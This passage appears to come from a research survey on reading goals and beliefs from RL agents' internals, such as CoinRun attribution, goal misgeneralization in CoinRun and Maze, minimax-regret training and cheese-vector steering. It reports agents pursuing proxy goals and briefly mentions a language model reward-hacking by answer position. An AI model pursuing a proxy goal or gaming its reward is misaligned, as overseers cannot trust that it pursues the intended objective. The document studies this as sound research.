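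Predicting the ideal Bayesian reasoner's state from the network's memory worked well, but the reverse often didn't. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts but may leave the network in different states, and which state it is in can't be determined from the counts. The networks had apparently kept details that an ideal reasoner would discard.

Untrained networks complicated the result, because their memory often translated into the Bayesian's state about as accurately as a trained network's did. Mikulik and colleagues suspect a "reservoir effect", in which a large random recurrent network gives almost every input sequence a distinct memory state and so preserves the history without being trained to. A flexible probe can then do the counting from that history. The untrained control therefore matters, and a simple probe is more informative than a powerful one.

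Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, repeated the comparison on a wider set of tasks and again found that untrained memory could pass the decoding test. They also trained agents with an added module that predicts the next observation and reward. In many tasks, agents with and without the module earned nearly the ideal reward, but those with it had internal states much closer to a Bayes-optimal agent's.

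In one task, pulling one lever reveals which of ten others gives the highest reward. The ordinary agent learned to pull that lever but did not consistently use the information.

### Hidden chemistry

*Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021) presents a DeepMind game with a richer hidden structure than physical settings such as size and mass, which are single numbers. The player dips stones into colored potions to make them more valuable, then drops them into a cauldron for points. A "chemistry" defines what each potion does, which stones can occur and what they are worth. A program draws one of 167,424 possible chemistries for each episode and keeps it for ten rounds, so experiments in the first round can help the player score in the other nine.

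Some rules hold in every episode. For example, the green potion always does the opposite of the red one. An agent that had mastered the game would store the current episode's chemistry in its memory and the pairing of red and green in its weights.

Two strong reinforcement-learning agents did not master the game, scoring 140 and 156 points. An ideal Bayesian player averaged 284, and a program that dipped stones at random until they reached top value averaged 146. Removing vision and movement from the game didn't help, as the better agent still scored 155.

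Wang and colleagues used this agent's behavior to infer what it had learned, without probing its memory. The ideal player needed fewer potions in the last round than in the first, but the agent used the same number in both. They also compared its choices with those of two artificial players, only one of which had the information that potions come in opposite pairs, and the agent resembled the other. When they added the true chemistry to the agent's input in the simplified game, its score rose almost to the ideal, so it could use the chemistry when given it but hadn't worked it out on its own.

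Extra training tasks, mainly counting the stones and potions of each kind, later brought the agent close to the ideal score in the simplified game. *A model-based approach to meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also reported significant improvements in that game from planning ahead during play.

In the original failure, an ideal observer could still have narrowed down the chemistry from the results of the agent's haphazard dipping. If the agent's memory kept a record of those events, a flexible probe might have decoded the chemistry from it even though the agent did not use that information.

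### Maps in the memory of agents without sight

*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) included the untrained control that the cube analysis lacked. Its agents had no camera and sensed only their own position and heading and the location of the goal. In simulated houses they had never visited, they still reached the goal 95% of the time, mostly by following walls.

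The agents had no collision sensor, but a linear probe on their memory predicted with 98% accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision. A probe on ten of the memory's 3,072 units reached 96%.

A larger decoder predicted the floor plan near the agent's route. Wijmans and colleagues scored each prediction by its overlap with the true plan, calculated as the floor area common to both divided by the area covered by at least one. The average overlap was 32.5% for trained agents and 12.5% for untrained networks that had followed the same routes. Training therefore accounts for much of the map, although the decoder also relied on what houses usually look like. For example, when an agent had walked along one wall, the decoder tended to add a parallel one, as in a corridor.

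The contents of the memory depended on the task. The agents tended to forget detours that had led nowhere. The researchers found no convincing evidence of maps in agents with a depth camera, perhaps because those agents could solve the problem more easily. An agent trained in a single house with fixed coordinates memorized the shortest routes, then failed completely in new houses. Its weights could store the layout because the house never changed.

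### Present in memory, or used by the agent

An agent may never act on information that a probe finds in its memory. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives an example from outside reinforcement learning. Probes could read nesting depth from the activations of small networks that had learned to match nested brackets, but removing the directions the probes found barely affected the networks' accuracy.

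A failed intervention can also mislead. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) studied language models that infer a task from examples, and found that changing activations at one position didn't control which task the model performed. The paper attributes this to the relevant information being spread over many positions.

The crudest test for agents with memory is to disable the memory. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) froze it at its average value, which reduced performance much more in agents trained with randomization than in those trained without it.

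Akkaya and colleagues had the simulated hand flip the cube 50 times in each of 10,000 trials. Flips got faster as a trial went on, settling at about 4 seconds, 1.6 seconds less than the first flip took. When the researchers wiped the policy's memory partway through, flips slowed down and then sped up again. When they left the memory alone and randomized the physics again instead, the policy also slowed down, and it failed more often than after a wipe. Outdated memory was apparently worse than none, as one would expect if the policy was acting on an estimate of the old physics.

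These interventions replaced all of the memory or all of the physics, so they don't show that the size estimate in particular affects the grip. Testing this would require changing only the part of the memory that encodes size and checking whether the fingers open wider.

Wijmans and colleagues took an agent's memory at the end of a journey and gave it to a second agent, trained to start with such memories, that had to make the same journey. The second agent's routes were 85% as efficient as the shortest path, against 63% for the first agent. A second agent that started with an empty memory reached about 72%, so the transplanted memory accounted for about 13 points of the gain. The memory of an untrained network gave no such benefit. This suggests that another agent can learn to use the map in the first agent's memory. To show that the first agent relied on its own memory, the researchers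 limited it to the most recent steps. Performance improved as they raised the limit, up to about a thousand steps.

*Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (2026) tested whether an agent could apply what it learned about one door to another. The agent faces doors that can open in one of four ways and updates an internal belief after each attempt. The researchers let the belief form on one door, then had the policy use it on a differently shaped door that opens the same way. They conclude from the results that the belief encodes the physics rather than the details of one encounter. A 2023 study of a maze-solving network similarly tested whether the network uses selected activations by replacing them with activations from other mazes.

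Even a variable that affects behavior may differ from the one the analyst has in mind. Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, argue that a recurrent policy's memory tracks how the expected future return would change if the state changed slightly. Friction affects that quantity, so a friction probe could succeed on a network that never represents friction separately. But their clearest measurements come from networks they trained to have this property.

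### Without the labels

Every probe described so far needed labels that a blind analyst doesn't have. Such an analyst must start with whatever structure they can find in the agent's memory without labels.

Akkaya and colleagues tried this on the cube policy. They recorded its 1,024 memory units over two minutes of play and used standard methods to group units that were active at similar times. They found four clear groups, each matching a skill, such as flipping the cube back toward the palm. None matched a physical setting, but the recording came from a single episode. If the cube's size and mass stay fixed throughout an episode, no method could find them in that recording. The researchers could name the groups only by comparing them with what the hand was doing at the time.

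A better design would collect memories from many episodes and look for the directions in which they differ most. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) analyzed agents this way as they repeatedly attempted the same maze or Procgen level, keeping their memory between attempts. Once an agent had adapted, its memory went around a closed loop and returned to that loop after a small disturbance. Untrained networks did not show this stability. The loop's shape depended on the task, and similar behaviors had similar loops.

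A blind analyst could learn from these loops that the agent distinguishes several situations, and which of them it treats alike. With the door-opening agent, the analyst might see the beliefs fall into four groups. But the loops and groups are unlabeled, so to discover that one group means "opens when pushed", the analyst would have to watch what happens in those episodes, and would then be using evidence from outside the internals. The largest differences may also be unrelated to the rules, since ordinary agents' memories contain so much incidental history. Wijmans and colleagues did find tidy clusters for collisions and turns, but only after a labeled probe had picked out the ten units to plot.

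Someone who has the simulator but not the training settings could do better by varying the usual candidates, such as friction, mass and gravity, and fitting a probe for each. Cube size would probably have been on that list too, but the opposite effects of Alchemy's red and green potions probably wouldn't. A probe couldn't have found that rule anyway, because the rule never varied.

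## Agents that learned a different goal from the one intended, 2020 to 2022

If the reward stays in the same place throughout training, the agent may learn to go to that place instead of to the object, as with the pyramid that always stood in the corner. This is similar to the problem caused by a rule that never varies. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers studied this in the Procgen games, first by examining an agent's internals and then by moving the reward after training.

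### What three of the games randomize

In CoinRun, the player runs and jumps past saws, chasms and pacing enemies to collect a coin. In Maze, a mouse looks for a piece of cheese. In Heist, the player picks up colored keys and opens locks of matching colors to reach a gem. Cobbe and colleagues describe what the program varies in each game:

| Game | Varies from level to level | Same in every level |
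|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Platform sections, crates, obstacles, artwork | The player starts at the far left and the coin is at the far right |
| Maze | Size (3×3 to 25×25), walls, position of the cheese, artwork | One piece of cheese, which gives the reward |
| Heist | Walls, positions of keys and locks, artwork | A gem behind locks, and keys that open locks of their own color |

The reward rule is constant in all three games, so the goal doesn't vary during training. In CoinRun the coin is also at the far right of every training level, as it was when *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game. An agent therefore earns the same reward throughout training whether its goal is to collect the coin or to reach the right-hand end.

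### Looking inside a CoinRun agent

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained an image-processing network on the original CoinRun. The agent failed in fewer than 1% of levels. Nine of the network's outputs set the action probabilities, and a tenth was the critic. Because only the coin gives reward, the critic's output is roughly the probability that the agent will finish the level, with a small discount for delay.

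Their main tool was attribution, which splits the critic's prediction into contributions from the activations in one layer. If $a$ stands for those activations and $F(a)$ for the prediction that the later layers compute from them, the contribution of activation $a_i$ is

$$a_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}(\alpha a)\, d\alpha$$

The contribution of $a_i$ is its value multiplied by the prediction's average sensitivity to it as all the activations are scaled up from zero to their actual values. The contributions add up to $F(a) - F(0)$. For example, if $F = 0.90 + 0.03 \times \text{coin} - 0.05 \times \text{saw}$, with a coin activation of 2 and a saw activation of 1, the coin contributes $+0.06$ and the saw $-0.05$, which raises the prediction from 0.90 to 0.91.

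The chosen layer had 32 channels. Hilton and colleagues collected attributions from a few thousand frames of play and used a standard factorization method to summarize them with a few combinations of channels. Most combinations were close to a single channel. The researchers named each combination by looking at the parts of the screen where it responded most strongly. The names included "buzzsaw obstacle", "coin", "enemy moving left" and "agent or enemy moving right". Naming the combinations this way required pictures from the game, so an analyst with only the weights could not have done it.

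The features also explained some of the critic's mistakes. Its prediction once jumped from 95% to 98% for a single frame because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background resembled a coin. Another time it dropped from 94% to 85% because the agent, which was gray-blue and crouching, resembled a buzzsaw.

To check the features, Hilton and colleagues edited the weights to blind the agent to one hazard at a time. A feature corresponds to a direction $v$ among the channels. They multiplied the next layer's incoming weights by $I - vv^\top/\|v\|^2$, which removes whatever the activations contain along $v$ and leaves the rest alone. When $v$ is a single channel, this amounts to cutting every connection from that channel. They then ran each network on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent hit when it failed:

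| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to left-moving enemies | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original, with buzzsaws made invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Each edit mostly affected the hazard it targeted. The extra collisions with right-moving enemies may have happened because enemies can turn around. Making buzzsaws invisible caused far more failures than the edit did, so the edit only partly blinded the network, which must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

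This is good evidence that the agent used these features to avoid hazards. But Hilton and colleagues report no such edit for the coin feature, the one that bears on the goal. They also point out a problem with attributing the network's prediction to the coin, since every level ends with both a coin and a long wall. If the prediction should rise by 2% when the end comes into view, the network could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Both versions predict equally well in training, so the attribution to the coin is weak evidence of what the agent would do without the wall.

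### More levels, more readable features

Hilton and colleagues also trained networks on different numbers of levels. Two researchers judged how many of each network's features were interpretable, without being told how many levels it had trained on. These are averages over two networks per row and, for the last column, both researchers:

| Training levels | Unfamiliar levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
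|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

Each network completed more than 99% of its training levels. One network trained on 100 levels had apparently memorized how many steps remained until the end, and its features responded to irrelevant background objects.

The judgments were noisy. For one of the 100-level networks, one researcher called 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The researchers could also partly guess the number of levels from how smoothly the critic's predictions rose, and they stopped judging once the trend seemed clear. Still, both researchers found a large difference between the 1,000-level and 30,000-level networks.

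Hilton and colleagues proposed a "diversity hypothesis" that a network forms readable features for a given kind of thing, such as objects, only if its training levels vary enough in that respect. When they do vary enough, such features usually appear. They called the hypothesis highly unproven. If it is right, training in CoinRun did little to make the network distinguish the coin from the end of the level, because the layout varied but the coin was always at the end.

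### Moving the reward after training

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 ordinary CoinRun levels and then tested it with the coin in random places. The agent still dodged obstacles and enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. The 2022 conference version used the name "goal misgeneralization", which Rohin Shah had proposed.

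A success rate can make this failure look like partial success. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. A script that moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often in the way. When the agent missed the coin, it could end up jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

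Koch and colleagues then trained agents with the coin placed randomly in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. Doing so in even 2% of levels cut the rate at which agents ran past the coin to about a third, although they died or got stuck more often. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) instead trained an agent with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level, and it went on to collect coins anywhere in the level.

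In Maze, Koch and colleagues always put the cheese in the top-right corner during training. When they moved it, the agent went to the corner instead of the cheese. Mini and colleagues later examined the internals of a related agent, trained with the cheese anywhere in the top-right five-by-five region. This agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

A second maze experiment removed position as a clue by placing the yellow gem at random during training. The agent then had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem, and it almost always chose the star. Neither choice counts as a mistake under the training reward, which never covered this case.

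The third game, adapted from Heist, rewarded the agent only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that pursued keys would do nearly as well as one that pursued the reward itself. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, even though half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of its own keys in the corner of the screen.

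All of these agents stayed competent, which separates a wrong goal from an ordinary failure. The conference version proposes a way to measure the difference by comparing two explanations of a path: it came from an agent heading for some square, or from a simple device reacting to whatever was in front of it. On scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid, a path straight to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, while one that wandered at random until it reached a memorized route had a probability of 0.07. However, the calculation needs a list of possible goals and soon becomes impractical in larger worlds.

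### The critic and the policy disagree

Training fits the critic directly to reward, so the critic is a natural place to look for the agent's goal. Koch and colleagues averaged the critic's predictions over 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The average was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

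They then let the agent pass through the wall at the end. The critic's prediction was highest just before the wall, so an agent following it would have stopped there or come back. In all 114 episodes where the agent reached the wall, the agent passed through and kept going right. The critic and policy therefore differed from each other and from the reward, which was for the coin. They shared their image-processing layers, so sharing layers doesn't guarantee that a policy and critic learn the same goal.

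This is harder to reconcile with the coin feature that Hilton and colleagues found. When Koch's group ran that published network in levels with moved coins, it ignored the coin too. Attribution had given the coin positive credit in ordinary levels, but it generally did not in these. The test was flawed because the modified levels also lacked the two gray squares that show the agent's velocity in the corner of the screen in the older CoinRun. Still, the simplest explanation is that the network could detect a coin in its usual surroundings without ever treating it as the goal.

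### Which goal the answer key records

An answer key for the CoinRun agent could record "the coin", which the experimenter rewarded, or "moving right", which the agent learned to do. The rewarded goal is in the simulator's code, but the learned goal has to be inferred from experiments, and the reliability of that inference depends on which alternatives the experiments rule out. Before the test with the passable wall, "reach the end wall" would have fit the agent's behavior just as well as "moving right".

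As with the pyramid, scoring by the first key would fail an analyst who correctly reports a strong drive to the right and pass one who guessed "the coin" from the game's name. So a study that scores analysts against the reward setting should either show separately that the agent learned the rewarded goal or state that it is testing whether analysts can recover the setting.

Even the second key might not correspond to anything represented in the network. Koch and colleagues define an agent's behavioral objective as the goal that is useful for predicting what it does, without assuming that the network represents that goal explicitly. "Moves right and avoids obstacles" may be a complete description of the CoinRun policy, in which case the network contains no representation of a target.

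More training of the same kind can't settle which goal an agent has. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a version of this for two objectives that have the same optimal policies in every training situation but very different ones elsewhere. If we know only that a training process produces capable agents that do well in training, we can't rule out that it will produce one that pursues the unintended objective. The same confusion can occur in language models. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), a model trained on questions whose correct answer was always option A learned to favor that position over the correct answer.

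### Making the learned goal match the reward

One remedy is to find the levels where the two goals require different behavior and train on them more. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call these distinguishing levels. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that the cheese is not in the corner in 1% of training levels. An agent that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that gets within 0.01 of the best possible average may never correct it. The theorem shows only that such an agent can exist, not that training will find it.

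Their alternative trains against an adversary that chooses the levels with the most regret, meaning the difference between the best possible return and the agent's own:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\Lambda} \left[ \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\Lambda) - V(\pi;\Lambda) \right]$$

Here $V(\pi;\Lambda)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ on the mix of levels $\Lambda$. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary keeps choosing them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if a policy observes the whole level and is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible value of this objective, its expected return on any mix of levels is also within $\epsilon$ of the best possible for that mix.

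In practice, the adversary must estimate regret and find the right levels. The experiments used three small grid worlds, two with cheese and one with keys and chests. Ordinary training on random levels produced the wrong goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the total in two of the worlds and about 1% in the third. The 2% result from CoinRun therefore seems specific to that game. In the world where the cheese was usually in the corner, every adversarial method succeeded when distinguishing levels made up 1% of the total, while ordinary training failed.

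The adversarial methods still failed when distinguishing levels were too rare. The adversary can't select such levels if they never appear and it can't create them by editing others. With keys and chests, one method did worse than ordinary training because it estimated regret from the best score achieved so far, which was a poor estimate of the maximum possible score. The best results came from an adversary that could edit levels and was given the exact maximum score. It succeeded at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000. The approach also assumes that the reward is correct in the unusual levels, which is easy to arrange in a simulator. Tests of blind reading could use this approach to train agents whose learned goal is more likely to match the reward setting.

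Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the agent's goal without any reward from levels where the coin had been moved. Their proprietary algorithm compared unlabeled images from those levels with the training data and produced two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. After a person chose the coin reward, further training raised the share of levels in which the agent got the coin from 59.13% to 71.70%. An agent that pursued the average of the two rewards reached 65.42%.

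Another option is a policy that people can read directly. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained a decision tree, a chain of simple tests on the input, in a grid world where the goal was always in the top-right corner and the lava never moved. The tree showed that the agent had solved that one layout without learning the general goal. The researchers already knew the intended goal when they read the tree, and they tested for misgeneralization on levels with randomly placed goals and lava.

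In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied which goals agents learn. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colors and shapes in mazes, most of them on one object and then another. They then gave each agent choices between pairs of objects, 276 pairs in all. A single score per object described an agent's choices well. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

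Shape usually mattered more than color in these agents, the opposite of the yellow-star result, so an analyst can't assume that one kind of feature always matters more. Features of the first goal also kept some of their value after the agent had trained on the second, so an answer key that listed only the latest reward would be incomplete.

Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, without examining its weights. An analyst who knows that history could use such a model to predict the learned goal, so a correct answer from them is weak evidence that they read the goal from the weights.

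## Locating and steering the goal in a maze-solving network, 2023

In 2023, Mini and colleagues looked inside the network of a maze agent that Koch's group had trained, a step that isn't needed to predict an agent's goal from its training history. They found activations that follow the position of the cheese and changed them to send the agent somewhere else. They knew the game thoroughly, and some of their steps would have been much harder without that knowledge.

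### One network, several destinations

The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. In a convolutional layer, each activation depends only on a small patch of the layer before it, and the same weights apply at every position. A channel therefore works like a rough map of the picture, where an object in the top left mainly affects the top left of the channel. The network has no memory. At each step it receives a new 64-by-64-pixel picture of the whole maze and outputs probabilities for moving in one of four directions or staying put.

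Because the cheese's position varied within its five-by-five training region, an agent that only went to the corner would often have missed it. Detecting the cheese therefore helped the agent during training, whereas the CoinRun agent never needed to detect its coin.

When the cheese can be anywhere in the maze, the agent usually goes to the cheese or the top-right corner, but occasionally it does neither. In one maze, it settles on the right-hand side, well below the corner.

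Mini and colleagues checked whether features of the maze predict whether the agent goes to the cheese or the corner. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares. The routes to the cheese and to the corner usually start out together and split at what the paper calls a decision square. The researchers ran the agent in 10,000 mazes and discarded those without a decision square or with the cheese in the region where it was placed during training, which left 5,239.

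The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, so someone who always guessed "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of features into a probability, was right 82.4% of the time on mazes held back for testing. That eliminates more than a third of the errors. It used three distances, and the agent was less likely to go for the cheese when any of them was larger:

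- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square;
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese;
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

The distance to the corner matters most. Without it, accuracy dropped to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point. The agent made a four-square detour for cheese near the corner in one maze, but did not make a two-square detour for cheese farther from the corner in another.

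The effect of the last distance is surprising, because an agent that simply maximized discounted reward would respond to the number of steps, not to distance through walls. The team had predicted this effect from shard theory, the view that training gives an agent several goals, each active in particular situations. On this view, seeing cheese nearby triggers the pursuit of cheese. The statistical evidence is modest because the distances are strongly correlated, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate. However, this effect kept the same sign when the researchers refitted the regression on 2,000 random splits of the data.

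### Subtracting the cheese

The team's first look inside the network was a simple comparison. They gave the network a picture of a maze with the mouse on its starting square, then the same picture without the cheese, and recorded the activations about halfway through the network both times. The layer they used has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. The difference is the "cheese vector":

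$$v = h(\text{maze with cheese}) - h(\text{same maze without cheese})$$

Here $h$ stands for all the activations in that layer. The researchers then let the agent play with the cheese in view and subtracted $v$ at every step. On the starting square, the subtraction leaves exactly the activations of the maze without cheese, so the agent must act as if there were no cheese. This isn't guaranteed on other squares, because the activations also depend on where the mouse is.

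The intervention still worked in most mazes. Across 100 mazes, it lowered the median probability of heading for the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03. As a control, the researchers added random numbers of similar size to the same layer, which made the agent's moves incoherent.

Adding $v$ had almost no effect, though it should have increased cheese-seeking if $v$ measured how strongly the agent was drawn to cheese. Peli Grietzer, a member of the team, suggested that subtracting the vector hides the cheese at one place in the picture. Adding it would then do little, because the network already detects cheese there.

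If this explanation is right, a vector from one maze should work in another only if the cheese is in about the same place. Mini and colleagues found that vectors often transferred when the two cheese positions were within about two tiles, but had no effect when the positions were far apart. Subtracting the vector led to the same moves as deleting the cheese from the picture in some mazes, but to different moves in a few others, so "hides the cheese" is only an approximate description.

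Alexander Turner, who supervised the project, made a similar vector for the corner. Grietzer had noticed that the agent is more attracted to the top right when the open squares extend closer to the corner of the picture (Turner, 2023, *Maze-solving agents*). So Turner opened a path to that corner in a copy of a maze and subtracted the original maze's activations from the copy's. Adding the resulting vector sent the agent all the way to the corner in mazes where it had stopped short before.

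Top-right vectors often transferred between mazes too, although one from a small maze led the agent to the middle of a larger one. At 20 times the normal strength, the vector pushed the agent down and to the left. Subtracting it had little effect, which Turner could not explain. Perhaps the vector encodes an open path to the corner, so subtracting it changes little in a maze without such a path.

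When Turner combined the two edits, subtracting the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector, the agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The cheese vector changes a whole layer. To narrow it down, Grietzer looked through the channels it affected and noticed that channel 55 was positive at the cheese and negative elsewhere. Setting the whole channel to zero slightly weakened cheese-seeking and had no other visible effect. The team then moved the cheese around in a maze editor and judged by eye that activity in 11 of the 128 channels moved with it.

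A search of another layer might not have found channels that track the cheese. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, inspected earlier layers of a maze agent from the same collection. They saw walls, paths and corners in the first layer. Further in, several channels marked the area around the mouse, but Trim and Grayston looked for one that singled out the cheese and found none. They suggest that the agent may have learned to disregard the cheese, or that detecting it takes deeper layers.

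A channel can follow the cheese without influencing the agent's moves. Mini and colleagues tested for influence by resampling, which works as follows:

1. Take maze A, with the mouse on the decision square, and note the agent's most likely action.
2. Run the network on maze B, which has different walls but has its cheese in the same place, and save the activations of the 11 channels.
3. Run the network on maze A again, replace those 11 channels with the saved ones halfway through, and let the remaining layers finish.
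4. Check whether the most likely action has changed.
5. Repeat with a maze whose cheese is in a different place.

If the channels carry only the cheese's position, replacing their activations with those from another maze should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When the cheese is elsewhere in the other maze, the agent should act as if its own cheese had moved there. Across 200 mazes, the most likely action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese's location differed and in 11% when it matched. The channels therefore influence the agent mainly through the cheese's position, but they also carry other information that sometimes affects its choice.

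The team also measured the average change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes, and compared the 11 channels with 11 others chosen at random:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 that follow the cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 others | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the first group responds to where the cheese is, as expected. But 0.88 is about 70% of 1.26, so most of the disturbance occurs even when the cheese hasn't moved. Turner thought the effect of the cheese's location was weaker than it should be if the hypothesis were entirely right. The average may understate this effect, though, because it includes many squares where the cheese matters little, so large changes at a few forks would barely affect it.

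### Steering with a single activation

If later layers use these channels to locate the cheese, a false signal in one of them should attract the agent to a place with no cheese. Retargeting tests this:

1. Choose a target square in the maze, which is up to 25 tiles wide, and find the matching cell in the 16-by-16 grid by scaling. The center of the tenth cell from the left is 9.5/16 of the way across, which falls in the fifteenth column of tiles. Each cell covers about one and a half tiles in each direction, so the aim is approximate.
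2. Run the network on the current picture as far as the layer with channel 55.
3. Set the activation in that cell to +5.5 and leave the other 32,767 activations alone.
4. Run the remaining layers and let the agent act on the resulting probabilities.
5. Do the same at every later step.

The team found the value 5.5 for the artificial signal by trial and error on one maze. The real cheese produces values of around 0.6 in this channel, about a ninth as strong. With this one change, the agent often walked to the target and ignored the real cheese.

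To measure success, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and calculated how likely the agent was to walk directly to each target. A long path involves more steps that can go wrong, so they took the geometric mean of the probabilities along it, which they call the normalized path probability:

$$\text{score} = \left(p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n\right)^{1/n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of steps on the shortest path from the starting square to the target, and $p_k$ is the probability that the agent takes the correct $k$-th step once it has reached the right square. If a path has three steps with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, their product is 0.216 and the score is its cube root, 0.6.

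Averaged over all the squares of 13-by-13 mazes, the score was 0.647 when the researchers edited only channel 55, and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels with a smaller value of +1.0. These scores describe single steps. The chance of walking a ten-step path straight to the target, without a pause or wrong turn, is 1.3% at a score of 0.647 and 2.6% at 0.695. The agent reaches its targets more often than this because it can still arrive after a mistake.

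Putting real cheese on the target square attracted the agent more strongly than either edit did. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other ways of tracking cheese that they didn't find. That is plausible, but an artificial spike may also poorly imitate the activity that real cheese produces.

Steering gets harder the farther the target is from the path between the agent's start in the bottom left and the top-right corner. On average, though, the edits made the agent more likely to reach targets at any distance from that path. In later measurements, success decreased as mazes got larger, contrary to Turner's early impression that small mazes were harder to steer in. For the largest mazes, the team guessed, without having run the statistics, that they could send the agent to the top left about half the time and to the bottom right about 14% of the time.

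### The networks trained with other cheese regions

Koch's group had trained 15 of these maze networks, each with the cheese placed within a top-right region of a different size, from a single square to 15 by 15. Mini and colleagues studied the five-by-five network first, and Turner avoided looking at results from the other networks so that he could make a fair prediction. He gave an 80% chance that the cheese vector would clearly work on at least seven of those 14.

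Turner reports that subtracting the vector reduced cheese-seeking in nearly all of the networks. The single-square network never went out of its way for cheese, so there was nothing to reduce. The two-by-two network rarely did, so its result was ambiguous, and the effect was messier in the 14-by-14 network. In the six-by-six network, adding the vector did increase cheese-seeking in one maze, so its failure to do so in the five-by-five network may not be a general rule.

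The behavioral pattern was less consistent across networks. Mini and colleagues repeated their regression on 13 of the networks (including the original), with about 550 mazes for each. In all 13, the agent was less likely to pursue cheese that was far from the corner or many steps away. But the straight-line distance from the decision square had no effect in three networks and the opposite effect in one. The idea that merely seeing cheese nearby triggers pursuit therefore has weaker support than the other two effects.

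Finding channels by eye may not work in other games. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a later study of a Heist agent, found no channels specialized in this way.

### Where the cheese is, or wanting it

Mini and colleagues described channel 55 as part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation". In the comments on their original post, a reader objected that the channel may simply encode where the cheese is. A signal that moves when the cheese is moved looks like a belief about the cheese's location. Similarly, giving a thirsty person wrong directions to a fountain changes where they walk but not how thirsty they are.

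The team replied that by "motivation" they meant the part of the computation that attracts the agent to a place, which depends on the cheese's location if there is any cheese. Channel 55 belongs to that part. They added that any motivation must eventually break down into simple operations, none of which looks like motivation by itself. They also noted that the channels have different effects. Editing channel 42, for example, seems to influence the agent only in certain parts of the maze, so each channel might start a slightly different kind of pursuit under slightly different conditions.

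The objector agreed that motivation has to consist of simpler things but doubted that editing beliefs could control more capable agents. The objector argued that if an agent makes complicated plans, nobody can reliably predict which false belief would get it to, for example, put the red balls in the blue basket. The team accepted this and said they were more interested in how training produces motivations than in controlling agents this way.

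The disagreement is partly about words, since the team's definition counts anything that helps attract the agent. But it also affects what an analyst can conclude from channel 55, and the experiments mostly support the objector's view. Adding the cheese vector didn't make the five-by-five agent seek cheese more. When the researchers resampled the 11 channels from mazes with cheese in the bottom right, the agent usually went to the top-right corner instead. The agent can thus go elsewhere even when a signal for the cheese's location is present, so whether it pursues the cheese must depend on something more.

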